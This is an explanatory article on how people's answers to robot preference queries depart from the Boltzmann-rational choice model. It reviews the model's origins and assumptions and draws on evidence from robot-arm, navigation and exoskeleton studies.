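# How people's answers to robot preference queries depart from the Boltzmann-rational model

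## What does a robot assume when it asks which motion you prefer?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants. The robot shows the person two or more motions, asks which is better, and uses a series of answers to estimate how that person values motions in general. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people find it difficult to steer a robot arm with many joints through the motion they have in mind, or to put a number on how good a motion is. Saying which of two motions is better is easier. But people slip, hesitate and change their minds, so the robot needs a rule for how far to trust an answer. Most systems use the Boltzmann-rational model, also called the noisily rational model.

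In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), participants ranked the ways a JACO robot arm could hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon. Suppose such an arm offers only two motions for handing over a full cup of coffee. Motion A takes eight seconds and tips the cup by at most five degrees, while motion B takes four seconds and tips it by fifteen degrees. Each complete motion is a trajectory, a sequence of positions or states over time, and the question "A or B?" is a preference query. Duration and largest tilt are features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory.

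People weigh such features differently: one user wants the item as fast as possible, as Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, observe, and another prefers a more cautious motion. The usual way to express this is a reward, a number that stands for how good a trajectory is for this person, which the robot computes as a weighted sum of the features:

R = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

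The robot can measure the features but not the weights, which it tries to learn. For a cautious person, each second might lower the reward by 0.5 and each degree of tilt by 0.4. Motion A then has a reward of −4 − 2 = −6 and motion B has −2 − 6 = −8, so A is better by 2.

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β. For two options that comes to

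P(A over B) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))).

With β = 1, the reward difference of 2 means the person should choose A 88% of the time. Suppose the robot instead offers A and a motion C that takes five seconds and tips the cup by ten degrees. C's reward is −6.5, so the difference shrinks to 0.5 and the probability of choosing A falls to 62%.

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity the probability of an error approaches zero. Raising β from 1 to 3 raises the probability of choosing A over C from 62% to 82%. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning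 Rewards*, report that earlier work often omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixes it at a heuristic value.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula predates robotics. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option makes an impression that varies from moment to moment, and that people pick whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the pairwise formula its modern statistical form in 1952, in which every option has a positive score and the probability of preferring one option is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula in the 1920s to rate chess players. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

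*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that Luce's rule becomes what psychologists call the Luce–Shepard choice rule if the score is the exponential of a reward, and that this becomes the model roboticists use if the options are trajectories. Thurstone's approach gives nearly the same model. He assumed that impressions vary according to a normal distribution. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the Boltzmann form, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. After rescaling, the choice probabilities under the two assumptions differ by at most one percentage point, so an experiment with a few dozen participants is unlikely to distinguish them.

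Early methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations assumed that the demonstrator acted optimally. According to Ghosal and colleagues, several groups then arrived at the Boltzmann model for different reasons, and roboticists later extended it from demonstrations to comparisons. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) were among the first to use it for comparisons of robot motions, in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*.

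The Boltzmann model is useful in practice because it lets a robot learn from an answer without treating it as certain. Suppose the robot thinks its user is equally likely to be the cautious person above or a hurried one, for whom a second costs 1 and a degree of tilt only 0.1. The hurried person would choose A over B 5% of the time. If the user picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "cautious" from 50% to 95%. If a cautious user picks B by mistake, the probability instead falls from 50% to 11%, but a correct answer to the same query later brings it back to 70%. A robot that treated every answer as certain would rule out "cautious" after the first mistake, and no later answer could restore it.

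In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give two more reasons for using the Boltzmann model. First, the same formula can interpret demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even switching the robot off, by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Second, the formula can be derived by maximizing entropy. Suppose the robot's only information about a person is how far, on average, the chosen option falls short of the best one. (For A and B at β = 1, the shortfall is 0.24, a 12% chance of losing 2.) Many patterns of answers share that average. Of these, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it builds in no other assumption about the person. Each value of the shortfall corresponds to exactly one β.

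This is a good argument for an engineer who has no data, but it is not evidence that people answer this way. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites neuroscience and psychology in the model's support. As Bobu and colleagues stress, however, the theory was developed for choices among distinct options, whereas robot motions vary continuously. Simulations, which fill much of this literature, don't settle the matter either, because the simulated users generally answer by the same formula that the robot assumes. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), for instance, tunes β until about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the reward. An algorithm can do very well with such users and still fail with real ones. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) calls the mismatch with actual human behaviour a bottleneck for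 human–robot interaction, especially in collaboration.

### What the model commits to

The model, as ordinarily used, involves at least seven assumptions that an experiment could contradict. Some come from the formula and others from how robots apply it.

- Only the difference in reward matters. Two dreadful handovers that lie 2 apart should divide a person's answers exactly as two excellent ones do, and it should make no difference whether the gap comes from time or from tilt. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that the usual model contains no account of attention. It has no place for a user who watches the clock and forgets about the coffee.
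- Errors concentrate in near-ties, the queries whose options have almost the same reward. At β = 1 and a difference of 6, a person should choose the worse motion about once in 400 answers. What counts is closeness in reward and not in appearance: a slow, level handover and a quick, tilting one can look nothing alike and still be a near-tie.
- β is the same for every query, every moment and every person. The formula would allow a separate value for each. The commitment comes from the habit of setting one number in advance, and it implies that a tired novice is as reliable as a fresh expert.
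- Answers are independent of earlier ones. Bıyık assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the person's reward, which is what allows the robot to multiply the probabilities of successive answers. A terrible handover a minute ago should not make the next one look good.
- Swapping the options changes nothing. If people choose A 88% of the time when they see it first, they should choose it 88% of the time when they see it second.
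- The display changes nothing. A trajectory enters the formula only through its reward, so a video, a simulation and the arm itself should all draw the same answers.
- A third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. If the robot shows A, B and C together, the predicted shares are 57%, 8% and 35%, and A still beats B by the same 7.4 to 1, though Bobu and colleagues doubt that this holds when some of the options resemble one another.

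The Boltzmann-rational model also predicts that answers about any three trajectories will satisfy stochastic transitivity. Ordinary transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to C and C to B also prefers A to B. Stochastic transitivity extends this to answers that vary from one occasion to the next. The weak version requires that if a person chooses A over C at least half the time, and C over B at least half the time, they also choose A over B at least half the time. Under the same conditions, the strong version requires that they choose A over B at least as often as the higher of the other two rates.

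The Boltzmann-rational model implies both, and it also implies the stricter condition that the odds multiply. In the example, A beats C with odds of 1.65 to 1 and C beats B with odds of 4.48 to 1, so A must beat B with odds of 7.39 to 1, which is the 88% from before. If people's answers reliably violated strong stochastic transitivity, they would count against the Boltzmann-rational model whatever the value of β. They would also count against Thurstone's model and any other in which the probability of a choice rises with the difference between two rewards.

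### Noise and systematic bias

The Boltzmann-rational model predicts some contradictory answers, so a contradiction is not in itself evidence against the model. If the cautious person compares A with C, C with B and A with B, once each, the three answers will form a circle about 12% of the time at β = 1, with each motion beating one of the others and losing to the third. A study that finds circles at about that rate is consistent with the model. Evidence against the model would be noise whose size or pattern differs from its predictions, or a systematic shift in the answers.

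The size of the noise is the weakest of these tests. If a designer sets β = 1 and users answer as though it were 0.5, the formula may still be right, and fitting β to the data will correct the number. The pattern of errors is a stronger test. Suppose a person chooses correctly 88% of the time when the difference is 2, as β = 1 predicts, but also errs on one query in twenty when the difference is 6, because their attention sometimes wanders. (An answer given this way, unrelated to the options, is a lapse.) No single β fits both results, because matching the error rate at a difference of 6 requires a β of about 0.5, which predicts only 73% correct answers at a difference of 2.

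A systematic shift, or bias, moves answers in a particular direction for a reason other than the reward. Suppose people lean towards whichever handover they see first, choosing A 93% of the time when it comes first and 83% when it comes second. An experimenter who shuffled the order and looked only at the total would find that people chose A 88% of the time, exactly as the model predicts. The experimenter would see the shift only after separating the two orders.

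Noise that follows the Boltzmann model slows learning, but it averages out over enough varied queries, and the estimate settles on the person's true weights. A bias tied to what the robot shows persists however many queries the person answers. For example, if the fast motions always come first, a tendency to pick the first option looks like a preference for speed, and each additional answer makes the robot more certain of the wrong weights.

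Biased answers can still be useful. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to people's answers improved reward learning even when those answers contained systematic biases that the formula does not describe. A lower β makes the robot more cautious in its conclusions but does not correct the direction of the bias. The model can therefore be useful in a robot even if it misdescribes how people choose, so its usefulness and its accuracy have to be tested separately.

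These assumptions are hard to test because nobody can observe a person's reward and count the errors against it. Researchers can instead assign people a reward. In the calibration procedure that Ghosal and colleagues use, participants answer according to four reward functions chosen by the researchers, with five queries for each, and the researchers then find the β that makes those answers most probable. This measures only how well people apply a stated goal. They may be less reliable about their own wishes, since they may not have settled wishes about how a robot should pass the coffee.

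The alternative is to measure retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same query twice. This doesn't require knowing the reward. At β = 1, the model predicts 79% agreement when the reward difference is 2 and only 53% when it is 0.5, so someone who reverses nearly half of their answers to near-ties is behaving as the model predicts.

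## How often do people contradict themselves, and do experts do so less?

The retest agreement that the Boltzmann-rational model predicts follows from its choice probabilities. If someone picks A with probability p at each asking, and the second answer does not depend on the first, they pick A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)². Retest agreement is the sum:

p² + (1 − p)².

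This gives the 79% for motion A against B in the coffee example, where p is 88%, and the 53% for A against C, where p is 62%. Someone who answers by flipping a coin still agrees with themselves half the time, so a person who repeats 60% of their answers is less consistent than that figure suggests. It corresponds to choosing the better motion only 72% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the person's reward stays fixed. Suppose someone walking in a powered leg brace prefers gentle assistance in the first few minutes and strong assistance an hour later, with a reward difference of 1 in each case. At β = 1 they pick the strong setting 27% of the time at first and 73% of the time later, so the two answers match only 39% of the time. If the reward were fixed, Boltzmann noise could not reduce agreement below 50%, so agreement reliably below 50% means that something changed between the two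 queries. Memory can raise agreement, since people who recall their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

Low agreement may only mean that the queries were near-ties, which some algorithms produce by design. An algorithm that searches for a person's favourite setting spends its later queries comparing settings close to that favourite, so the person will look less reliable as the session goes on even if β stays constant.

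The Boltzmann-rational model predicts how agreement between a person's repeated answers changes with the reward difference, so a different relation would be evidence against it. At β = 1, agreement should keep rising as the difference grows, reaching 99.5% at a difference of 6. If lapses of attention made one answer in twenty wrong, agreement would level off at about 90%, however large the difference. Testing this requires knowing the reward differences, and estimating them from the same answers would be circular. One way to avoid this is to estimate the person's weights from one set of queries and measure agreement on another.

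Violations of stochastic transitivity would be stronger evidence, but they take many answers to establish. Suppose a person chooses A over C 62% of the time and C over B 82% of the time, but A over B only 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 82%. A researcher needs about 100 answers to each of the C–B and A–B queries for the gap between 82% and 70% to reach two standard errors. Comparing two exoskeleton settings can take 45 seconds, so those 200 answers would take two and a half hours of walking.

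Tests for self-contradiction have to examine each person's answers separately. If one person ranks three motions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Their pooled answers violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although nobody has contradicted themselves.

### Arms and mobile robots

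Experiments with robot arms and mobile robots rarely ask anyone the same query twice. The sessions are short, and repeats are of little use to an algorithm that picks the most informative queries. Merker and colleagues gave participants ten queries for each of two tasks and chose each new query based on the earlier answers. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six queries per task, and the researchers kept the experiment to three conditions to avoid tiring them. Participants in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) answered the same 25 navigation queries three times, but on a different display each time, so the display might explain a changed answer.

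A navigation experiment in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru et al., 2020) comes closest to checking whether people answer consistently. In it, 31 people drew traffic rules for a factory robot on a map, such as one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. They then chose between pairs of routes up to 20 times each, often weighing a broken rule against a shorter journey. The algorithm treated every answer as certain, so each choice ruled out all the weights that would have favoured the other route. For 4 of the 31 people, no possible set of weights was left.

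The figure of 4 in 31 is a minimum count of contradictions, because a mistaken answer often leaves the robot with the wrong weights rather than none. The algorithm also stopped asking about a journey once the remaining weights agreed on the best route, so contradictions could appear only between answers about different journeys. If these people had chosen correctly 88% of the time, 20 answers would have contained 2.4 mistakes on average, most of which must have gone unnoticed.

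They may well have done better than 88%, because the screen listed each route's duration and the rules it broke, so participants could read the trade-off instead of judging it by eye. Some of the four may also have been perfectly consistent in a way that a weighted sum cannot express, for example by tolerating either of two violations alone but refusing both together.

### Wearable robots

Exoskeletons, motorised frames that people wear to help them walk, have produced better data. The wearer feels each option in their legs, a few numbers describe the assistance, and a researcher can change those numbers without telling the wearer.

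In 2022, Kim Ingraham, Elliott Rouse and colleagues had twelve newcomers and twelve experienced users choose their own settings on powered ankle exoskeletons. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* describes the method. Participants walked on a treadmill while holding a tablet that showed a blank grid. One axis changed the strength of the push and the other its timing, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. In repeated trials, participants moved around the grid until the assistance felt right, which took the newcomers 1 minute 45 seconds on average.

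The researchers who ran the ankle experiment were surprised by how precisely people found their preferences. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* extends self-tuning to the hip, with eleven participants and four timing settings. It cites the ankle experiment as evidence that people can consistently identify a preference by feel alone.

The Boltzmann-rational model offers a rough way to convert how consistently people return to the same spot on a grid into how consistently they would answer pairwise queries. Suppose the reward falls with the square of the distance from the favourite setting, and treat the final position as a Boltzmann-rational choice from the whole range. Repeated settings then form a bell curve. If a query offers the favourite and a setting one standard deviation away, β times the reward difference is 0.5, and the person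 should pick the favourite 62% of the time. At two standard deviations, the product is 2 and the person should pick the favourite 88% of the time. A person who returns to a setting quite precisely can therefore still be unreliable when choosing between two neighbouring settings. The conversion probably overstates the consistency of pairwise answers, because someone at the tablet can go back and forth many times before settling.

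People's repeated answers can also differ because their preferences change. In the same experiment, the newcomers came to prefer stronger assistance as they gained experience, which explains some of the difference between their early and late settings. A researcher who treated all of that difference as noise would set β too low.

Other exoskeleton researchers have asked wearers to compare settings, then checked whether they still preferred the ones the algorithm chose. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), thirteen people each completed three trials. The algorithm tuned four settings with fewer than 50 forced choices, using a neural network trained beforehand on other preference data. Wearers preferred the result to randomised settings 88% of the time on average.

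That 88% is a poor measure of how reliable people are, because it counts a failure whenever the algorithm had found the wrong setting, even if the wearer answered faultlessly. Randomised settings also tend to lie far from the favourite, which makes the comparisons easy. Still, the figure implies a lower limit for retest agreement. If every comparison came out 88 to 12, repeating them would give 79% agreement. Agreement would be higher if some comparisons were closer than others but the average stayed the same.

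Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, made the check harder by testing each person's favourite against similar patterns of assistance. Eight people walked for 20 seconds with one pattern, 5 seconds with no assistance and 20 seconds with another pattern, then said which they preferred. The researchers chose these timings in a pilot so that people would not tire or forget the first option. After twelve comparisons and a rest, the participants compared their learned favourite, in random order, with versions that changed the peak torque by 2 newton-metres or shifted the timing by 7% of a stride.

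Most people stuck with their favourite, but the check failed for four of the eight when the researchers altered the rise time, which is how long the push takes to build up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that wearers care less about the build-up once the peak comes at the right moment with the right force. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the two versions were nearly tied, and the model predicts failures in such cases.

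The learned favourites support this reading. The rise time for extending the hip could range from 10% to 20% of a stride, and the eight people's favourites had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for values picked at random from that range. The timing of the extension peak had the same range, but the favourites clustered near the lower end, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. So the algorithm had probably learned what people wanted for the timing of the peak and little or nothing about the rise time. It had only twelve answers from which to learn six weights, and it used the formula with β fixed at 1.

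The smallest experiments used Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm called CoSpar and tested it on three people. Each walked 20 times with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres and compared each walk only with the one before, because users had trouble remembering more than two. They could also suggest a longer or shorter step. At the end, each person ranked the step lengths that the algorithm had rated best, middling and worst, without being told which was which. All three rankings matched the algorithm's, which would happen once in 216 times if people ranked at random. But comparing the best with the worst is easy, and during the learning phase people could answer "no preference", which kept some of the near-ties out of the data.

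Six people later tuned six features of the gait on the same machine. Each then compared their predicted favourite with four random gaits, without knowing that the learning phase had ended. They preferred the favourite in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people chose it every time, one chose it three times and one chose it once. If everyone had an 88% chance of choosing the favourite in each comparison, the chance that at least one of the six would choose it no more than once would be about 4%. More likely, the algorithm's prediction was wrong for the person who chose it once, or that person was much noisier than the others. Repeating the same four questions would have distinguished these explanations, since a person with a different taste would have given the same answers.

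In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map how much a person likes every kind of gait, good or bad. Three people each tried 40 gaits, labelled them "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and could also compare each gait with the previous one. The algorithm learned from the first 30 gaits and predicted the labels of the other 10, mostly to within one category. Li and colleagues list the high noise in the labels as a limitation. They suspect that prior experience and the order of the gaits contribute to the noise, and propose an experiment to measure it directly.

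### What expertise changes

Most of this evidence concerns what experienced users want, and very little concerns how consistent their preferences are. Experts might be less noisy (a higher β), want something different from novices, or judge one part of a task reliably and the rest poorly. A robot should respond differently in each case.

Lower noise in experts' answers is the hardest of these to establish, because a person's answers depend only on the product of β and the reward weights. An expert who answers more consistently may perceive the motions more accurately or may just care more about the difference between them, and both would produce the same choices. Ghosal and colleagues assign everyone the same reward so that only β can vary, but then the experts are not answering about their own preferences.

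There is better evidence that experience changes what people want. In Ingraham's experiment, experienced exoskeleton users preferred much stronger assistance than newcomers, and the newcomers moved in that direction as they walked. Li and colleagues estimated how much each gait feature mattered to each of their three participants by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much this disrupted the predictions. For the two experienced users, step duration and sideways pelvis roll mattered most, with scores of 0.30 and 0.33 for one and 0.36 and 0.38 for the other. For the new user, forward pelvis tilt mattered most, at 0.45, and the other three features scored between 0.16 and 0.23. With only one novice in the sample, this could easily be individual variation unrelated to experience.

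Wilde and colleagues had a larger group, with 21 novices and 10 people who had used the system once before. The novices' traffic rules varied more in how much they slowed the robot, and the comparisons led to bigger time savings for novices. Wilde and colleagues think the repeat users understood better how much their rules would slow the robot, so they wrote fewer that they would later give up. If so, experience changed how well people foresaw the consequences of their own instructions, rather than how noisy their answers were or what they preferred.

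A robot that pools answers from people with different preferences will treat their disagreement as noise. Suppose an expert always chooses strong assistance and a novice always chooses gentle assistance. Each has perfect retest agreement, but the pooled answers are split evenly, so the best-fitting β is 0.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) models experts who know only part of the task by letting β depend on the query as well as the person. A barista might have a high β when comparing two handovers that differ in tilt, but a low β when they differ in the strain on the robot's joints. For some queries, nobody has a high β because each option falls within a different person's speciality.

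In a test of the idea, four simulated teachers, each with a speciality, compared the motions of a pole balancing on a cart and of a simulated walking figure. Drawing a teacher at random for every query gave average final scores of 396 out of 1,000 for the cart and 259 for the walker. Sending each query to the teacher with the highest β for it raised these to 756 and 890. The gain for the walker is clear, but the gain for the cart is only about 1.7 standard errors because the five runs in each condition varied so much.

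Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried asking about pairs of similar motions, which are more likely to fall within a single speciality. When the best teacher answered, this raised the walker's score further, to 950, but lowered the cart's to 580, possibly because queries about very similar motions are uninformative. When they also favored queries on which the robot's reward estimates differed, the scores were 939 for the walker and 794 for the cart.

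The teachers in these experiments were programs whose β the algorithm knew. With real people, it would have to infer who is good at what, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman's first attempts suggest this is difficult. The experiments show how much a robot could lose by ignoring people's specialities if people have them, but they don't test whether people do.

### One β for two people

Suppose a designer fits a single β to equal numbers of answers from two people with the same weights, one with β = 0.5 and the other with β = 3. The table gives the share of correct choices.

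| Reward difference | User with β = 0.5 | User with β = 3 | Both together | β that fits the combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 82% | 69% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 73% | 99.8% | 86% | 0.93 |
| 6 | 95% | nearly 100% | 98% | 0.62 |

Two people with different values of β can each follow the Boltzmann-rational model exactly, yet their pooled answers do not fit it for any single β. The pooled answers look like those of one fairly sharp person on near-ties and one rather careless person on easy queries. Lapses of attention also produce too many errors when the difference between options is large, so a researcher who sees this pattern in pooled data cannot tell whether people's attention wanders or some people are noisier than others.

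Repeating queries would help show whether the errors belong mostly to one person. At a reward difference of 2, a single person who is right 86% of the time would give the same answer both times in 77% of repeated queries. The two people in the table average 80%, because one of them almost never changes their answer. The 3-point excess is small, but it grows with the gap between the two people.

Using the same β for both users distorts how much the robot learns from each answer. Suppose one of two motions is better by a difference of 2, and the robot starts with even odds on which one it is. An answer from the noisier user should move the odds to 2.7 to 1, and an answer from the sharper user should move them to about 400 to 1. With β set at 0.93, an answer from either user moves them to 6.4 to 1. The robot therefore gives the noisier user's answers too much weight and keeps asking the sharper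 user questions they have in effect already answered.

In *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, Hostettler (2024) tested whether a robot could guess a user's preferences from their age or background before asking anything. Online, 930 people each watched five pairs of videos of an industrial arm and said which movement they preferred. The pairs contrasted slow with fast, smooth with jerky, ordinary with odd rotations, a small with a large range of movement, and an approach from the side with one straight at the viewer. Hostettler then tried to predict the answers from gender, age, region, education, affinity for technology and experience with robots.

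The six characteristics together predicted preferences poorly. Their Nagelkerke's R², which runs from 0% (no explanatory power) to 100% (perfect prediction), ranged from 0.6% for rotations to 5.2% for smoothness. Most people in every group preferred smooth movements, ordinary rotations and a large range. The majority's choice differed by gender and age only for speed. The fast arm was the choice of 57% of men and 43% of women, and of 54% of people aged 30 or under and 44% of those over 30.

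Experience with robots made people somewhat more likely to prefer the large range of movement but had no significant effect on the speed they preferred. However, only 41 of the 562 people whom Hostettler counted as experienced described their experience as extensive. According to the University of Michigan, height and weight, which experts often use to tune exoskeletons, had no effect on the settings people preferred.

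Noise accounts for some of the low scores. Each person in Hostettler's experiment judged each pair once, and if some of those answers were slips, even someone who knew exactly what people wanted could not have predicted them all. A robot also gets noisy answers, but it can still predict better by asking. Learning that a user is a man raises the probability that he prefers the faster arm from about 50% to 57%. One answer from the noisier user in the table, at a reward difference of 2, raises it from 50% to 73%.

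## Do people judge the reward the robot has in mind?

A person can watch closely and answer consistently without answering according to the difference in reward. They may judge how well the robot acted rather than what it achieved, treat similar motions as a single option, or miss a difference that matters to them. Repeating the queries cannot reveal any of this, because someone who always judges by the wrong thing will give the same answers again.

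### Clips that stop before the task is done

The coffee handovers are complete motions, but many systems show people short clips from a longer task. These systems assume that people compare the total reward collected within each clip, called the partial return. The partial return doesn't account for where the clip ends. If a clip ends with a van one street from its destination, people will probably count that position in its favour.

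Suppose a delivery van on a grid loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Two three-move clips start on the same square, four moves from the destination. In the direct clip, the van heads straight for the destination and stops one move short, for a partial return of −3. In the wandering clip, it picks up two coins and ends five moves away, for a partial return of −1. At β = 1, a person who judges by partial return picks the wandering clip 88% of the time.

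Regret measures how much the van's decisions cost it compared with the best it could have done. If the value of a square is the most points the van can still earn from there, and nothing depends on chance, then

regret = value of the first square − (partial return + value of the last square).

The first square is worth 46, because the van needs four moves to earn its 50 points. The direct clip ends on a square worth 49, so its regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. The wandering clip ends on a square worth 45, so its regret is 46 − (−1 + 45) = 2. A person who judges by regret picks the direct clip 88% of the time, which reverses the prediction from partial return. Both predictions use the Boltzmann formula and differ only in whether partial return or regret takes the place of the reward.

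The distinction usually disappears for complete motions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the two models give identical probabilities when both motions start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The coffee queries therefore don't have this problem.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested both accounts on people whose reward they knew. They recruited 143 people online, taught them a delivery game with points expressed as dollars, and let them drive the van around a ten-by-ten grid. The grid had coins, roadblocks, costly brick roads and sheep, and hitting a sheep ended the game with a loss of $50. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people because of their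 responses to a survey about the game, and those of another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. The researchers scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual answer), so lower is better. A coin flip scores 0.693, partial return scored 0.620 and regret scored 0.573. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56%, respectively, for the actual answer.

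These gains look small partly because participants could also answer "same", and on those answers neither model can do better than a coin flip. But the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so partial return would probably do better on an ordinary set of queries.

Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer to each model, but this improved none of the fits. This is weak evidence that lapses are rare, because the researchers had already removed everyone who expressed a preference for hitting a sheep, and a lapse on an easy query can look exactly like that preference.

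When trained on sets of roughly 20 to 90 answers, a learner that assumed people answer by regret reached near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed they answer by partial return. With 180 answers or more, both always reached it.

Partial return did this only because the researchers had added queries to help it. With only the first 1,437 answers, it scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving 1, while regret scored 0.999. If two clips have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so a partial-return learner cannot determine from the answers whether a move loses or gains a point. If it concludes that moves gain points, its best plan is to keep moving and never arrive. The added queries removed this ambiguity by including clips in which the van finished early.

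### What the person expects to happen next

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose an alternative to regret called the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the person's estimate of the value of the last position. Unlike regret, it does not depend on where the clip started. Suppose one van starts ten moves from the destination and drives three moves straight towards it. A second van starts four moves away and dawdles until it is five moves away. The first van has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, but their bootstrapped returns are 40 and 42. A person who judges by bootstrapped return therefore tends to prefer the second van, even though it dawdled.

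The delivery data fall between the regret and bootstrapped-return accounts. Knox and colleagues fitted a model with free weights on the value of the first square, the partial return and the value of the last square. Regret requires weights of −1, 1 and 1, and bootstrapped return requires 0, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.548. Participants gave the value of the last square almost full weight, but gave the value of the first square only about half the weight that regret requires.

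Bootstrapped return also allows for the person being wrong about the world. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A robot that assumes regret, and that the person understands the grid, will conclude that the left edge is rewarding in itself. A robot that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the answer to the person's expectations and still learn that they want the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy support this with a proof and simulations. The delivery experiment could not test whether people's mistaken beliefs affect their answers in this way, because participants had learned the rules and had to pass a survey on them.

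There is evidence that people's expectations of the robot affect their answers, at least when those expectations concern its skill. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) compares a short road along a cliff with a longer road away from it. The cliff road is the better choice only for a car that can drive it without mistakes. In the paper's study with human participants, simple interventions that changed what people believed about an agent's abilities also significantly changed their preferences. Two users with the same reward may therefore give opposite answers because one trusts the robot more.

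If a robot assumes partial return when people judge by bootstrapped return, it will mistake being about to succeed for having succeeded. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for queries that compare single moves from the same position. Even with unlimited answers, the robot learns a reward for each position that equals the position's value plus a constant.

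They give an example in which a robot can earn a large reward by passing through a state where it loses 1 point per step. The robot learns that this state is valuable, so it stays there forever and earns the worst average reward possible. A handover arm with the same fault might hover beside the user's hand and never let go of the cup. Nobody has measured how often this happens with real users. However, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) have tried to prevent such mismatches by training people to answer as the robot assumes.

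### When similar motions share votes

When a robot shows three or more motions, people's answers may also depend on how similar the motions are. Suppose a left and a right route around an obstacle are equally good, so people choose each half the time. The robot then adds two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the first. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, people would now choose each of the four routes 25% of the time, so the left route would lose half its share although it is as good as before. It seems more natural that people would still choose the left route half the time and split the other half among the three routes on the right.

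Bobu and colleagues built this idea into a model called LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each option's usual score by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

P(A) ∝ exp(βR_A) / (s(A, A) + s(A, B) + s(A, C) + …).

The similarity s between two motions is greatest when their features are identical and falls along a bell curve as the features move apart. If the three right-hand routes count as identical to one another and completely unlike the left one, each has three times the left route's total similarity. The left route then stays at 50% and each right-hand route gets 17%.

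To test this, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online to choose a path across a small grid, and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. In a control group of 40, 47.5% chose the left route over an equally long one on the right. The other 37 saw two more routes on the right, and 41% chose left. For this second group, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

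Two problems weaken this evidence. The test treated the control group's 47.5% as exact, and allowing for sampling error in both groups reduces the gap between 41% and 23% to about 1.8 standard errors. Each person also chose only once, so the test can't distinguish a departure from the Boltzmann-rational model from differences in people's preferences. Suppose nearly half of people firmly prefer the left side and the rest firmly prefer the right. Extra routes on the right would then split only the choices of people who prefer the right, and the left share would stay near 47.5% even if everyone followed the model exactly with a high β. Showing both sets of routes repeatedly to the same people would separate the two explanations.

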